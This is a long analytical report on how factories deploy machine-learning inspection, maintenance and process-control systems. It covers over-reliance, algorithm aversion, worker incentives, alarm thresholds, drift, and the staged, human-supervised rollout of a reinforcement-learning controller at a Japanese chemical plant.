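Workers using the AI caught no more defective boards than the AI did alone. Those with heat maps almost always caught the two defective boards that the AI missed, but they had the final say and passed about two others that it had correctly flagged. A plant could avoid this loss by rejecting a board whenever either the worker or the AI rejects it. In this test, that rule would have let through at most about 0.6% of defective boards and rejected about 2% of good ones. The first figure could be far too optimistic because it is based on only two AI misses, but any plant that logs both verdicts can check it on its own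 boards.

The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the score by itself helped or hurt. Defects were unusually common, at 14% of boards. At one defect per thousand parts, a worker would see about one bad board in every five such batches, and might well look less carefully.

### Do explanations raise accuracy or only compliance?

Senoner and colleagues ran the same test with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on images with lesions and on images without, from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with heat maps followed more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%).

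Accuracy rose because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 images. The heat maps led the average radiologist to accept about four more correct predictions and about 0.3 more wrong ones. If heat maps kept raising the acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions by as much as they did here, they would stop helping once the AI was right on fewer than about 42% of images. A model's accuracy is unlikely to fall that low across all parts, though it might on a new type of defect.

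Other kinds of explanation can do more harm. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of AI help on raters labelling items. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with the evidence and reasoning behind it did significantly worse than raters with no help. Their odds of a correct label were 54% lower, so a rater who would have been right 70% of the time unaided would be right about 52% of the time. The estimated drop was less than half as large, and not statistically significant, when raters saw only the verdict or got help without a verdict.

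The difference is probably because a heat map points to a place the worker can inspect. If the AI has marked a speck of dust, an experienced worker can see that it is dust. A written argument for a wrong answer is harder to check and may be persuasive. This favours marking the suspicious spot at an inspection station over generating a paragraph about it.

Hiding the model's answer is not a clear improvement either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested 122 low-confidence items, which resemble the cases that a model with abstention would pass to a person. The AI was right on only 46 of them. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers call this difference over-reliance, but people did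 no worse than unaided even where the AI was wrong. Another group answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers. This group did not show the same difference, but it scored about 8 points below unaided people on the items the AI got right.

Over-reliance may grow as models improve. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people tend to accept a very good AI's recommendations without thinking, so a firm may have to use a lower-quality AI to keep its staff attentive. The paper studies recruiters, who can seldom check whether they chose well. Inspectors can get quicker feedback if the plant puts known bad parts on the line.

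A recent trial on a working assembly line shows how hard it is to detect over-reliance. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot arm with a camera that inspects kitchen hoods at a Silverline factory. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the part 82% less often, and the quality check took 61 seconds instead of 82. The researchers interpret the fewer glances as a lighter visual workload, but they might equally mean that operators had stopped checking. That would matter because the defect detector was only about 85% accurate, although most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, which are less serious than missed defects. Only a count of the defects that operators missed before and after the system was introduced could settle the question.

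### Algorithm aversion in the laboratory

Much of the debate about trust in models goes back to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In five studies, participants forecast outcomes such as business students' success or air passenger numbers. Those who had seen an algorithm make errors were less likely to choose it, even when it had outperformed the human alternative.

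Later experiments support only part of this. *Understanding algorithm aversion* found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice people reduced their use of an automated adviser more than their use of a human one. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, by Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 87 participants decided how high to stack sandbags against a flood in ten successive rounds. The first forecast was badly wrong, but those advised by the algorithm did not turn against it, and over the following rounds they came to use its advice more than those advised by a human expert used theirs. With 87 people the study could have missed a moderate aversion, but its repeated decisions resemble inspection work more than a single choice does.

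Two large reviews suggest that the average aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined experiments on 76,142 consumers and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If one person rated a human service and another rated the same service from an AI, the human version would get the higher rating about 56% of the time. The second review covered more than 160 studies and found that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than humans and the task needs no personal touch, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Checking a circuit board needs no personal touch, so by this finding workers should accept a model they believe is better than they are.

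How harshly people judge an algorithm's mistakes also depends on whether they think algorithms are the usual way of doing the job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 605 online participants about a loudspeaker factory where either an analyst or an algorithm had missed 12 of 30 faulty speakers. When participants read that most manufacturers used human analysts, they judged the algorithm's misses 0.68 points more severely than the analyst's on a six-point scale. When they read that algorithms were the norm, the gap shrank to 0.23 points. In a parallel scenario about college admissions, 55% still recommended the human after the mistakes and 11% the algorithm when humans were the norm, compared with 18% and 19% when algorithms were.

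These participants judged from outside, as a head office or a customer would. If real customers react similarly, the first plant in an industry to install machine learning inspection will face the harshest reaction to a defect that reaches a customer, which gives each plant a reason to let others go first.

People also seem to be more wary of algorithms when more is at stake. In the laboratory experiment *When it really matters* (2026), participants were less willing to use an algorithm that was recognisably better than a human expert when the decision was especially important. Risk aversion in the strict sense doesn't explain this, because if a decision can only be right or wrong and the algorithm is right more often, even an extremely risk-averse person should choose the algorithm.

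In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues proposed letting people slightly adjust an algorithm's output as a remedy for algorithm aversion. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 participants who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged or do without them, 51.1% chose the model. When they could shift each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% did. Showing participants how the model weighed weather and time of day made little difference to how many chose it (63.9%, against 60.2% without). Participants who saw this had a slightly lower average error (109 bicycles, against 116), but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect that small.

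Letting participants adjust the model's predictions improved results only because it got them to use the model. The model was off by about 80 bicycles on average, compared with 100 for participants who could adjust its predictions freely and 128 for those who had to use it unchanged or not at all. A plant might similarly let operators shift a recommended machine setting within a narrow band, accepting slightly worse settings in exchange for wider use. This isn't certain to work, since Kilburn and Jackson (2025) found in *Algorithm Aversion Persists* that being able to customise a decision aid had no significant effect on trust. However, they measured how people felt about the aid, while Bohlen and colleagues measured whether people used it.

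### When workers override instructions on the job

Field experiments have the advantage that workers know the job and live with the results. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and in what order to fill it. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2021) reports that packers departed from the instructions on 5.8% of packages, which on the whole slowed them down. The researchers distinguish cases where packers knew something the algorithm did not from cases where the instructions were too complicated to carry out easily. For example, a packer may know that a soft item will fold, or may take a larger box to avoid working out a tight fit.

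The researchers then changed the algorithm to predict which packages the packers would move to a larger box and adjust its instructions accordingly. Alibaba assigned orders at random to the old or new version. On the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026) argue more generally that if people will follow advice only partly, the most useful recommendation may differ from the decision that would be best if they followed it exactly.

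Stopping people from overriding an algorithm can also improve results, at least if the firm chooses the cases carefully. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran an experiment on 32,000 retail products in 12 countries in which they blocked some of the price changes that staff proposed, and results improved on average. But they blocked only changes that were already predicted to do badly, so the experiment doesn't show that staff should lose the power to change prices.

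There is less evidence from factories. *Case Study on Operator Compliance to Scheduling Decisions in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2018) found that a plant's performance depended heavily on whether operators processed jobs in the order the scheduling software chose. A scheduling algorithm that performs very well in simulation may therefore perform poorly in a plant if operators don't follow its schedule.

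Overrides can also keep a system from improving. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, a retelling of a Business Insider report, describes managers who distrusted a staffing algorithm and used loopholes to add hours because they feared that too few workers would hurt their area's output. The constant overrides seem to have made the algorithm harder to improve. The managers may have been wrong about the staffing, but their caution made sense for them, since they would answer for a shortfall while someone else would benefit from the savings.

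### Reputation and pay

Workers may reject good advice because of how accepting it makes them look. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American remote workers to sort images with AI recommendations and told them they could get more work if a human-resources evaluator approved. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, workers followed it less and sorted less accurately. In an earlier draft (2025), Almog had to reverse 14% of the recommendations accepted by workers whose reliance was hidden to bring it down to the level of the observed workers.

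The theoretical paper *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) shows why overriding an algorithm can be rational. A worker who never overrides it finds it hard to justify keeping the job. In the model, workers therefore override the algorithm even when their own judgement is less accurate, and they do so more when its quality is more uncertain.

An inspection station that logs every verdict also gives reviewers a reason to disagree with the model, because a reviewer who agrees with it all year looks unnecessary, even if agreeing was right every time. The plant could instead judge reviewers by how accurately they classify known good and bad parts mixed into the line, so that agreeing with a correct model counts in their favour.

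Workers' pay can affect adoption more than their beliefs about the machine. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2015), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, studied football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, where cutters stamp hexagons and pentagons out of sheets of artificial leather. The researchers invented a cutting tool that wasted less leather and gave it to a random selection of firms. Nearly all the firms stood to gain from the tool, but few were using it after 15 months.

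Most firms paid cutters and printers by the piece. The new tool slowed them down, at least at first, and they got none of the savings on material. A cutter who earns $100 a month and works 10% more slowly for three months loses $30. Cutters therefore had good reason to tell the owner that the tool didn't work, and an owner who had never used it would find that hard to dispute.

Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation with a second experiment. In some of the firms, they offered one cutter and one printer a single payment of about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the tool. Adoption rose significantly. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL, adds that the ability of workers or managers, the firm's size and the quality of its footballs did not explain the slow adoption.

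The tool was a piece of metal that did the same thing every time, so fear of unpredictable behaviour can't have been the obstacle. An owner answering a survey might still have reported that the tool was no use, because the cutters said so. Workers on output bonuses could resist a learned model in the same way if its false alarms interrupt the line. American plants that tie pay to targets do use less AI. A better model would help somewhat by raising fewer false alarms, but changing the bonus might be cheaper.

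By contrast, workers have an incentive to use AI that makes them faster. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* describes a randomised experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for the grocery service Instacart. AI guidance on where to find products raised productivity and service quality, and the gains depended on the shopper's experience. Instacart pays by the order, so a shopper who finishes sooner can take another one.

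Less formal evidence suggests that factories often neglect the people who will use these systems. For Harvard Business Review's *The Best Manufacturers Build AI with Workers Not for Them* (2026), consultants collected video diaries from 85 frontline workers and found deep distrust of the tools and of employers. More than three-quarters of the workers were dissatisfied with their training. The consultants advise companies on such problems and have not published the data. Magnani, Joblot and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting technological transformation in manufacturing*, reported more mixed feelings among production operators, who saw opportunities in AI but sometimes found it intrusive.

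### Unions and works councils

Organised workers can bargain over the terms on which a system is introduced. In Germany, a works council has a legal say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An inspection station that records each worker's verdicts and speed would normally be covered, so the plant needs the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board. Since 2021, works councils have also been entitled by law to an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when they have to assess AI.

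This can delay a trial, but it could also improve how people use the model. A works agreement might bar managers from seeing individual workers' overrides, and Almog's results suggest that workers would then follow good advice more often. But the ban would also make it harder to detect a reviewer who approves everything, as two of the Siemens workers did, so the agreement would need another check, such as anonymous results for each shift.

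Recent disputes over automation have mostly been about jobs rather than reliability. In October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days over pay and automation, and the contract they won in 2025 kept a ban on fully automated port equipment. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea warned that no humanoid robots could enter the company's plants without the union's consent, after the company announced plans to use them in factories. A more reliable robot would not settle such a dispute, because it would threaten more jobs.

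Unions do not seem to keep AI out of American factories. McElheran and colleagues found that unionised plants used more AI than other plants, after allowing for size, industry, education and management practices. Unionised plants may gain more from automation because their wages are higher. Unions may also negotiate training or a share of the gains, which would work like the payment to the Pakistani cutters. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and some of the AI it counts hardly affects production workers. Still, workers' resistance is probably not the main barrier, since unionised plants use more AI and only 9% of managers named employee attitudes as the obstacle.

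## How inspection and maintenance models run once installed

An inspection model usually gives each part a score, and the station rejects parts that score above a threshold the plant chooses. The plant can make inspection stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold, without retraining the model. Raising it rejects fewer good parts but lets more defective ones through.

### Why plants accept so many false alarms

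Suppose the score is the true probability p that a part is defective. Passing the part costs p × E on average, where E is the cost of an escape. Rejecting it costs (1 − p) × R, where R is the cost of a false reject. The plant should therefore reject the part if

p > R ÷ (R + E)

With the earlier costs of $2,000 and $5, the threshold is 5 ÷ 2,005, or about 0.25%. The station should therefore reject a needle that has a 1% chance of being defective, even though 99 out of 100 such needles are good. If a person rechecks every rejected needle for 60 cents and always judges correctly, the threshold drops to about 0.03%, so it is worth raising even more false alarms.

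Factories were this cautious before they used learned models. *Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production* (Pfab, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) contains the data that Pfab and Rothering later used, from a Siemens production line in Bavaria. In 132 days, the line's rule-based camera sent 440,274 suspect solder joints to human inspectors, who found defects in 4,622. That is about 94 false alarms for each real defect, or 3,300 a day.

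Engineers rarely have true probabilities, so they set the threshold by testing. Vision Systems Design's *Next-Gen Machine Vision* describes a supplier's system that learns from about 200 pictures of good products and none of defective ones. Engineers then choose the threshold using known good parts and parts with planted defects, typically within a 45-minute installation. This is much quicker than collecting hundreds of real defects, but like any test on staged defects, it can miss problems with detecting real defects that differ from the planted ones.

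Choosing a threshold is also hard with real defects. In Pfab and Rothering's experiments, a model could let through at most 1% of defects. With the threshold chosen in hindsight, the best model met this limit and cleared about 92% of the false alarms. But a plant has to set the threshold in advance. When the researchers did so, the model met the limit in only about two runs out of ten, judging by its average score, even on test data from the same period. A slightly weaker model met it in about seven. A plant that can't set the threshold precisely has a reason to make it stricter and accept more false alarms.

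### Second checks

A person checks every alarm on the Siemens line, but some designs, like the one Pfab and Rothering tested, first filter the alarms with another model. Krishnaraj and Chopade describe a semiconductor inspection system whose last stage accepted 99.44% of good units, though 1.8% of the units it accepted were defective (a precision of 98.2%). They warn that filtering too aggressively can hide real defects.

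A model can also refer its doubtful cases to a person, but a badly chosen cut-off can remove most of the benefit. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a laboratory test on pictures of surface defects, sent every picture on which the model was less than 90% confident to human review. This rule caught both of the model's errors but sent 237 of the 270 pictures to a person. A 60% cut-off would have caught both errors with only 14 reviews, but nobody could have known that before seeing the results, and a cautious plant would probably have chosen 90% too.

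Some plants keep the old check until the new one has proved reliable. In *Deep learning for the quality control of thermoforming food packages*, engineers used a learned model to inspect part of each package's seal and a rule-based program to inspect the rest, then expanded the model's share in phases. In a 75-minute test of the final version, the false-reject and escape rates were both 0.03%, and the station rejected 0.76% of packages. If these figures are shares of all packages, the model missed about 4% of the bad ones.

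### Error rates on the line

Two papers report how the errors of installed inspection systems changed over time. *DVQI*, by Chung, Li and colleagues at DarwinAI (2023), describes a station the company developed to compare circuit boards with a reference board and show suspected faults to an operator. A large electronics manufacturer used the station for over a year, and it checked about 55.5 million components in the first 12 months. In *Detecting Machining Defects inside Engine Piston Chamber with Computer Vision*, Abagiu, Cojocaru and colleagues (2023) describe a camera system they built to replace a person who looked for defects inside engine blocks at a car manufacturer.

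| | False rejects at first | False rejects later | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | 1.72% of components, in the supplier's own tests | 0.11% of 5.7 million components, in one month on the line | 3.7% in the supplier's own tests, no figure from the line |
| Engine blocks | 100 in 1,200 blocks (8.3%) | 1 in 1,205 blocks (0.08%) | No rate, and only 11 defective blocks among 7,171 |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.11%, the circuit-board station raised about 6,300 false alarms in the month, or 13 for each of the 473 defective boards it caught. The operator had to dismiss about 260 a day. At the rate in the supplier's tests, the station would have raised about 98,000 in the month, more than ten per board.

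Chung and colleagues attribute the improvement to the operators' feedback, which they used to improve the model. But operators could also turn down the station's sensitivity for a particular component, which would cut false alarms and let more defects through. Without a recheck of the boards that the station passed, nobody can tell how much each contributed. For comparison, Chung and colleagues cite a Sandia National Laboratories study in which human inspectors missed 20% to 30% of defects across several kinds of task. The study did not measure inspectors at this plant.

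From the month's results, the manufacturer expected the station to add about $90,000 a year in value on one line. Roughly a third was labour savings, because people no longer had to check the first board of every batch by hand, and the rest was from less waste and rework.

The engine-block model had been 100% accurate on its test pictures. On the line, dried washing fluid mixed with dust left marks that looked like defects, and uneven lighting caused more false alarms. The team added pictures of these marks to the training data, labelled as good, and false alarms nearly disappeared. The added pictures could also have taught the model to overlook a real defect under a mark. Even if the model caught all 11 defective blocks, 11 is too few to rule out a true miss rate as high as 24%, and some of them seem to have been test pieces.

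A single accuracy figure can leave unclear how many defects a model misses. *A Double-Branch Surface Detection System for Armatures in Vibration Motors* reports that a model agreed with a factory's quality staff on 98.9% of about 360,000 parts made in one day, of which about 2% were defective. That means they disagreed on nearly 4,000 parts, and about 7,200 parts were defective. The model could have missed none of the defects, if every disagreement was over a good part it rejected, or 55% of them, if every disagreement was over a defective part it passed.

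### Models that advise engineers and leave the line alone

A model can improve a process without inspecting individual parts. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, worked with the chip maker Hitachi ABB Power Grids. They had records of 1,197 production batches, or about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements from 200 process steps. Yield, the share of chips that pass the final electrical test, varied a good deal between batches.

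They trained a model to predict each batch's yield from the measurements. They then used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among the measurements, and added up the shares for each step. Two steps stood out, one that implants atoms into the silicon and one that etches it. The engineers couldn't adjust the measurements directly, but several machines could do each step, and the model associated some machines with much better yields.

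Hitachi ABB tested this by splitting 24 wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, into four equal groups that differed only in the machines used for implantation and etching. On a scale from 0 to 100, the yield was 38.2 with the worse machine at both steps, 50.6 with the better implanter, 85.7 with the better etcher and 86.0 with both. Nearly all the gain came from the etcher. Because the control group used the worst machines, the company also compared the result with its usual average and found that yield losses had fallen by 21.7%.

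The engineers then found physical causes. Two implanters shed particles, and one type of etcher scratched wafers while loading them. A simpler linear method, tried for comparison, pointed to the implanting step but missed the etching step. In a later rollout on another product, the model identified two etching steps that the company's usual quality tools had missed, and yield losses fell by 51.3%. That figure simply compares five months before with two months after, and the company had chosen the product because its yield was low, so some recovery might have happened anyway.

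This arrangement suits a cautious manufacturer. A wrong suggestion would have spoiled part of one test batch, and once engineers had changed the routing, the gain no longer depended on the model staying accurate. But if an oven always runs too hot, the model can't connect the temperature with defects, because the temperature never varies.

*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a chip manufacturer whose engineers asked for a small decision tree, a model they could read as a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree pointed to certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer controlled some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) describes a classifier at the company Amedac that shows engineers the type and location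 of a chip defect with a confidence score, and the engineers decide what to do.

### Predicting failures that rarely happen

Well-run factories have few breakdowns from which a maintenance model can learn. *Sensor-Based Predictive Maintenance with Reduction of False Alarms* (Hermansa, Kozielski and colleagues, 2021) covers crushers at a coal power plant and gantries at a steelworks, where past failures were mostly too rare to learn from. The firms wanted a system that would work from the first day without flooding operators with alarms. Such systems usually learn a machine's normal vibration and temperature and flag departures, but a departure may only mean that the machine has a heavier load.

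*Dynamic classifier auditing by unsupervised anomaly detection methods* (2024), a paper on packaging machines in logistics centres, warns that a classifier trained on a handful of failures tends to predict "no failure" every time, which makes it useless.

*Present Status and Future Growth of Advanced Maintenance Technology and Strategy* (Jin, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) points out that a plant that replaces components early learns little about how they wear out. The plants that most fear breakdowns therefore have the fewest examples of them, which worsens the shortage of failure data.

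### Why most alerts are wrong

Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied about 700 heavy trucks owned by an American maker of consumer goods. In 2020 the firm bought an AI tool that uses data from the trucks' sensors to warn technicians of likely engine breakdowns. Trucks aren't production machines, but the study provides an unusually complete record of a maintenance model in use.

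The tool issued a high-severity alert before 21.4% of breakdowns and in only 2.3% of the weeks without one. Breakdowns occurred in about 1.7% of truck-weeks. If b is the share of weeks with a breakdown, h the share of breakdowns that follow an alert and f the share of quiet weeks with an alert, the share of alerts that a breakdown follows is

b × h ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

In 10,000 truck-weeks there would be 170 breakdowns, and the tool would give an alert before 36 of them. It would also give about 226 false alerts in the other 9,830 weeks, so only 14% of its 262 alerts would precede a breakdown. If a better tool warned of 90% of breakdowns with the same false-alarm rate, about 60% of its alerts would still be false, because weeks without a breakdown are so much more common. For a machine that fails in one week out of a thousand, about 96% of the better tool's alerts would be false.

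Technicians repaired the truck in the same week after 36.6% of high-severity alerts. Those repairs may have prevented breakdowns, so some of the 226 alerts may have been right. Even if every one of those repairs prevented a breakdown, about half the alerts would still have been false.

False-alarm rates from short tests can mislead buyers. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports one false alarm in 20 tests and acknowledges that the rate would rise if the system monitored healthy machines for longer. At the reported rate, a plant testing 100 healthy machines daily would get about five false alarms a day.

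### Savings and ignored alerts

Technicians at the trucking firm ignored most alerts, and they may often have been right to. If an alert means a 14% chance of a breakdown, an immediate repair saves money only if a breakdown costs more than about seven times as much as the repair. They could also see the sensor readings and knew what a repair would cost that week.

Harris and Yellen estimate that the tool saved $240 to $480 per truck per year, about 85% of what perfect use of the available data could have saved. The savings came from fewer unnecessary repairs rather than fewer breakdowns. The firm had bought the tool to identify trucks at risk of breaking down, but it helped mainly by letting technicians leave trucks without alerts on the road. These estimates depend on a model of how technicians decide. Simple counts showed no significant change in repairs or breakdowns, which Harris and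 Yellen attribute to higher repair costs after the pandemic began.

Workers sometimes ignore good alerts too. Jin and colleagues visited an aerospace plant whose early-warning system was accurate and raised few false alarms, but operators ignored it and the plant got little value from it. The researchers couldn't establish why. At a maker of railway equipment, staff acted on three early warnings about an industrial washing machine and prevented a failure each time. Those warnings came from control charts and people looking at sensor readings, without a learned model.

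One possible reason for ignored alerts is that developers rarely ask mechanics what would be useful. *Systematic Literature Review on Visual Analytics of Predictive Maintenance* found that most studies consulted maintenance staff while exploring the data but not while building or installing the model. One remedy is to withhold weak alerts. In *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026), an assistant built into maintenance software summarises a machine's condition, and fixed checks revise or remove any conclusion that the work orders and sensor data don't support.

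### Drift in service

*On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (2021) lists changes in earlier process steps, factory layout, and operators' training and preferences, as well as the familiar changes in materials and machines. Plants don't always record these changes. The data from the Siemens line drifted, but Pfab and colleagues don't know when or why. Somebody may have reprogrammed the camera without telling them. Several inspectors took turns labelling the boards, so a change in the labels could mean worse boards or a stricter inspector.

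People notice a rise in false alarms because they have to deal with them, but a rise in missed defects is not easy to notice. Staff can check a part or machine when the model's confidence drops, but this won't catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. In *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* (2020), machine learning practitioners, one of whom predicted the quality of motherboards for the computer maker Inventec, asked for a tool that would alert them to drift and show its cause.

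Operators can often respond to false alarms themselves, while specialists decide on retraining. *Predictive Maintenance in Building Facilities* describes this arrangement for heating and similar equipment, where the building's staff can change the alarm threshold immediately but a machine learning specialist updates the model on a schedule. Operators of the circuit-board station could adjust its sensitivity in the same way. Because staff see false alarms but not escapes (defects the system misses), their adjustments will tend to reduce alarms and increase escapes.

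Retraining can have the same bias. For the engine-block model, the team regularly collected pictures the model had marked as defective, corrected their labels and added them to the training data. Defects the model missed would never enter this collection. Letting the model label its own pictures is riskier still because, as *Trimming the Risk* points out, it is likely to mislabel the difficult cases.

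### Which behaviours come from demands for reliability

A recurring behaviour in these systems probably results from a demand for reliability if the plant would drop the behaviour once missed defects or breakdowns became cheap.

| Behaviour | Example | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over-cautious | The Siemens camera raised 94 false alarms for each real defect | Reliability, because the high cost of an escape justifies a strict limit |
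| Deferring to a person | Operators review the faults that the circuit-board station flags | Mostly reliability, though it costs less where inspectors already work at that point |
| Logged | The circuit-board station records every detected defect, and Amedac's classifier supports audit logs | Partly reliability, since customers want parts to be traceable, but logging is also cheap |
| Frozen | The truck tool's alerts followed the same pattern for 20 months | Unclear, since the circuit-board supplier kept updating its model |
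| Narrow | The engine-block camera looks for one class of defect in one place | Mostly cost and data, since each new task needs new pictures |

At these stations a person sees only the parts that the model flags, so a doubtful part that scores just below the threshold passes without human review. A model that returned "undecided" for such parts would send them to a person.

Harris and Yellen mention no validation rule that forbade retraining the truck tool. The supplier may have had no reason to retrain it, so a frozen model isn't in itself evidence of a cautious buyer. A model's narrow scope isn't either. The engine-block team is already building a separate system with its own network to check for a safety pin in the piston locking mechanism, which suggests that the car manufacturer would accept more models if someone collected the pictures.

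All of this evidence is skewed towards installations that worked. The people who built the circuit-board and engine-block systems also wrote the papers about them. If the car manufacturer had given up after the first 1,200 blocks, when ten out of eleven alarms were false, there would probably be no paper. Pfab and colleagues note that companies also withhold data for fear of revealing expertise to competitors. The published error rates are therefore a better guide to what a successful installation can achieve than to what a typical buyer should expect. Outsiders tend to report less flattering results. Economists with access to the trucking firm's full records found no fall in breakdowns, and the aerospace plant's ignored warnings became public because researchers visited.

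## Systems that act: process control, robots and language-model agents

A model that sets a valve, moves a robot arm or edits a program changes the conditions for its own next decision, so one mistake can lead to another, whereas an inspection model that misjudges one needle does not affect the next. Plants that let a model act usually run it first in shadow mode, where its decisions are recorded but not used, then in advisory mode, where operators choose whether to follow them, and only then let it act without an operator's approval.

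### From watching to acting

| Stage | Condition for moving on | What the stage can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator and old records | The model is stable and its benefit is clear | Behaviour that the simulator gets wrong |
| Shadow mode | The model's choices stay within limits, and experienced operators agree with them | Where those choices would have led |
| Advisory mode | Operators have followed the model for months without trouble | What it does when nobody rejects its odder ideas |
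| Closed loop | None, but limits, a fallback and a stop button stay in place | Failures too rare to have happened yet |

Shadow mode is a weaker test for a model that controls a process than for one that inspects products. In inspection, a plant can directly compare two verdicts on the same needle. In process control, a model might recommend opening a valve by two points when the operator leaves it alone. Ten minutes later, the state of the process reflects the operator's choice, and the log has no record of where the model's choice would have led, so the plant can measure how often the two disagree but can't tell which was right.

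Advisory mode fills part of this gap, because the operator enters the setting the model recommends and the process responds. But operators will tend to refuse the strangest suggestions, which are the ones that most need testing.

Once a model controls the process directly, the plant keeps its settings within limits. If the model may move a valve by at most two points every 15 minutes, a faulty model needs an hour to move it by ten, which gives staff time to respond to an alarm. The fallback must be able to take over from whatever state the model has left the process in. Operators also need a stop button that they feel free to press.

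### Why controllers learn in a simulator

Some controllers use reinforcement learning, in which the software tries an action, receives a score (called a reward) for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. It has to make mistakes to learn, and on a live line each mistake may spoil product.

Suppose a controller needs 10,000 tries, one every 15 minutes. Learning on the real process would take 104 days, and if one try in ten spoiled $500 of product, the spoiled product would cost $500,000. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than the plant would finish in two and a half hours and spoil no product. Engineers can also use it to rehearse a failed pump or a sudden storm, which nobody would stage in a real plant.

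A simulator can also leave out something important, such as the wear on a valve, and the model may then learn to move the valve constantly because nothing in its training penalized the movement. Tan and Hoffmann add that a detailed physical model of every machine would be uneconomical, and that plants are overhauled every few years without anyone updating the engineering data. A simulator therefore suits a large process that runs for decades better than a grinder that a needle maker might replace.

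Designing the reward is just as important, because a controller rewarded only for keeping a tank at a steady level is not trained to save steam.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The automation company Yokogawa and its customer ENEOS Materials have documented one closed-loop case unusually well. ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in Yokkaichi, Japan, using a distillation column to separate it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Quality can suffer if the liquid level in the column fluctuates. The column can use waste heat from the plant, which reduces the amount of steam the company has to buy or make.

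Conventional controllers could not balance these aims when rain or snow suddenly changed the temperature, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. ENEOS chose this column because it did not want to replace controllers that already worked well, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy for industrial safety. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed the learning method in 2018, then tried it on a rig of three water tanks and on a simulation of a whole plant. For Yokkaichi they built a simulator of the column and trained a model on it. Engineers then checked the model against past data, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and against live data (Yokogawa, 2022). They also asked whether veteran operators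 were satisfied with its instructions. The team retrained the model if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear.

For the next six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed the accepted settings into the control system themselves. If the model made recommendations as often as operators had adjusted the valves, the operators reviewed about 17,000 of them.

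Starting on 17 January 2022, the model controlled the valves for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. ENEOS kept using it through temperature differences of about 40°C between winter and summer, and formally adopted it in March 2023. By 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems that ENEOS attributed to the model.

According to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The model keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target, and fixed rules restrict its settings. The existing alarms remain active, as do the interlocks, which block any unsafe operation regardless of the controller's output. Operators can stop the model and return to the ordinary control system.

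Even after six months in advisory mode, the AI moved the valves in ways operators had not thought of. A member of the production team recalls in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop it. They had a stop button but were unsure whether they were allowed to use it.

The results come from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, and some are less impressive than they sound. Yokogawa (2023) reported 40% lower steam use, but that is a share of the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not of the whole plant's steam. The same announcement reported that one model could stay in use after changes made during a maintenance shutdown, while Yokogawa's later customer story describes a new version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both could be true if there were two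 shutdowns, but a plant can't tell from these accounts whether a model will still work after an overhaul.

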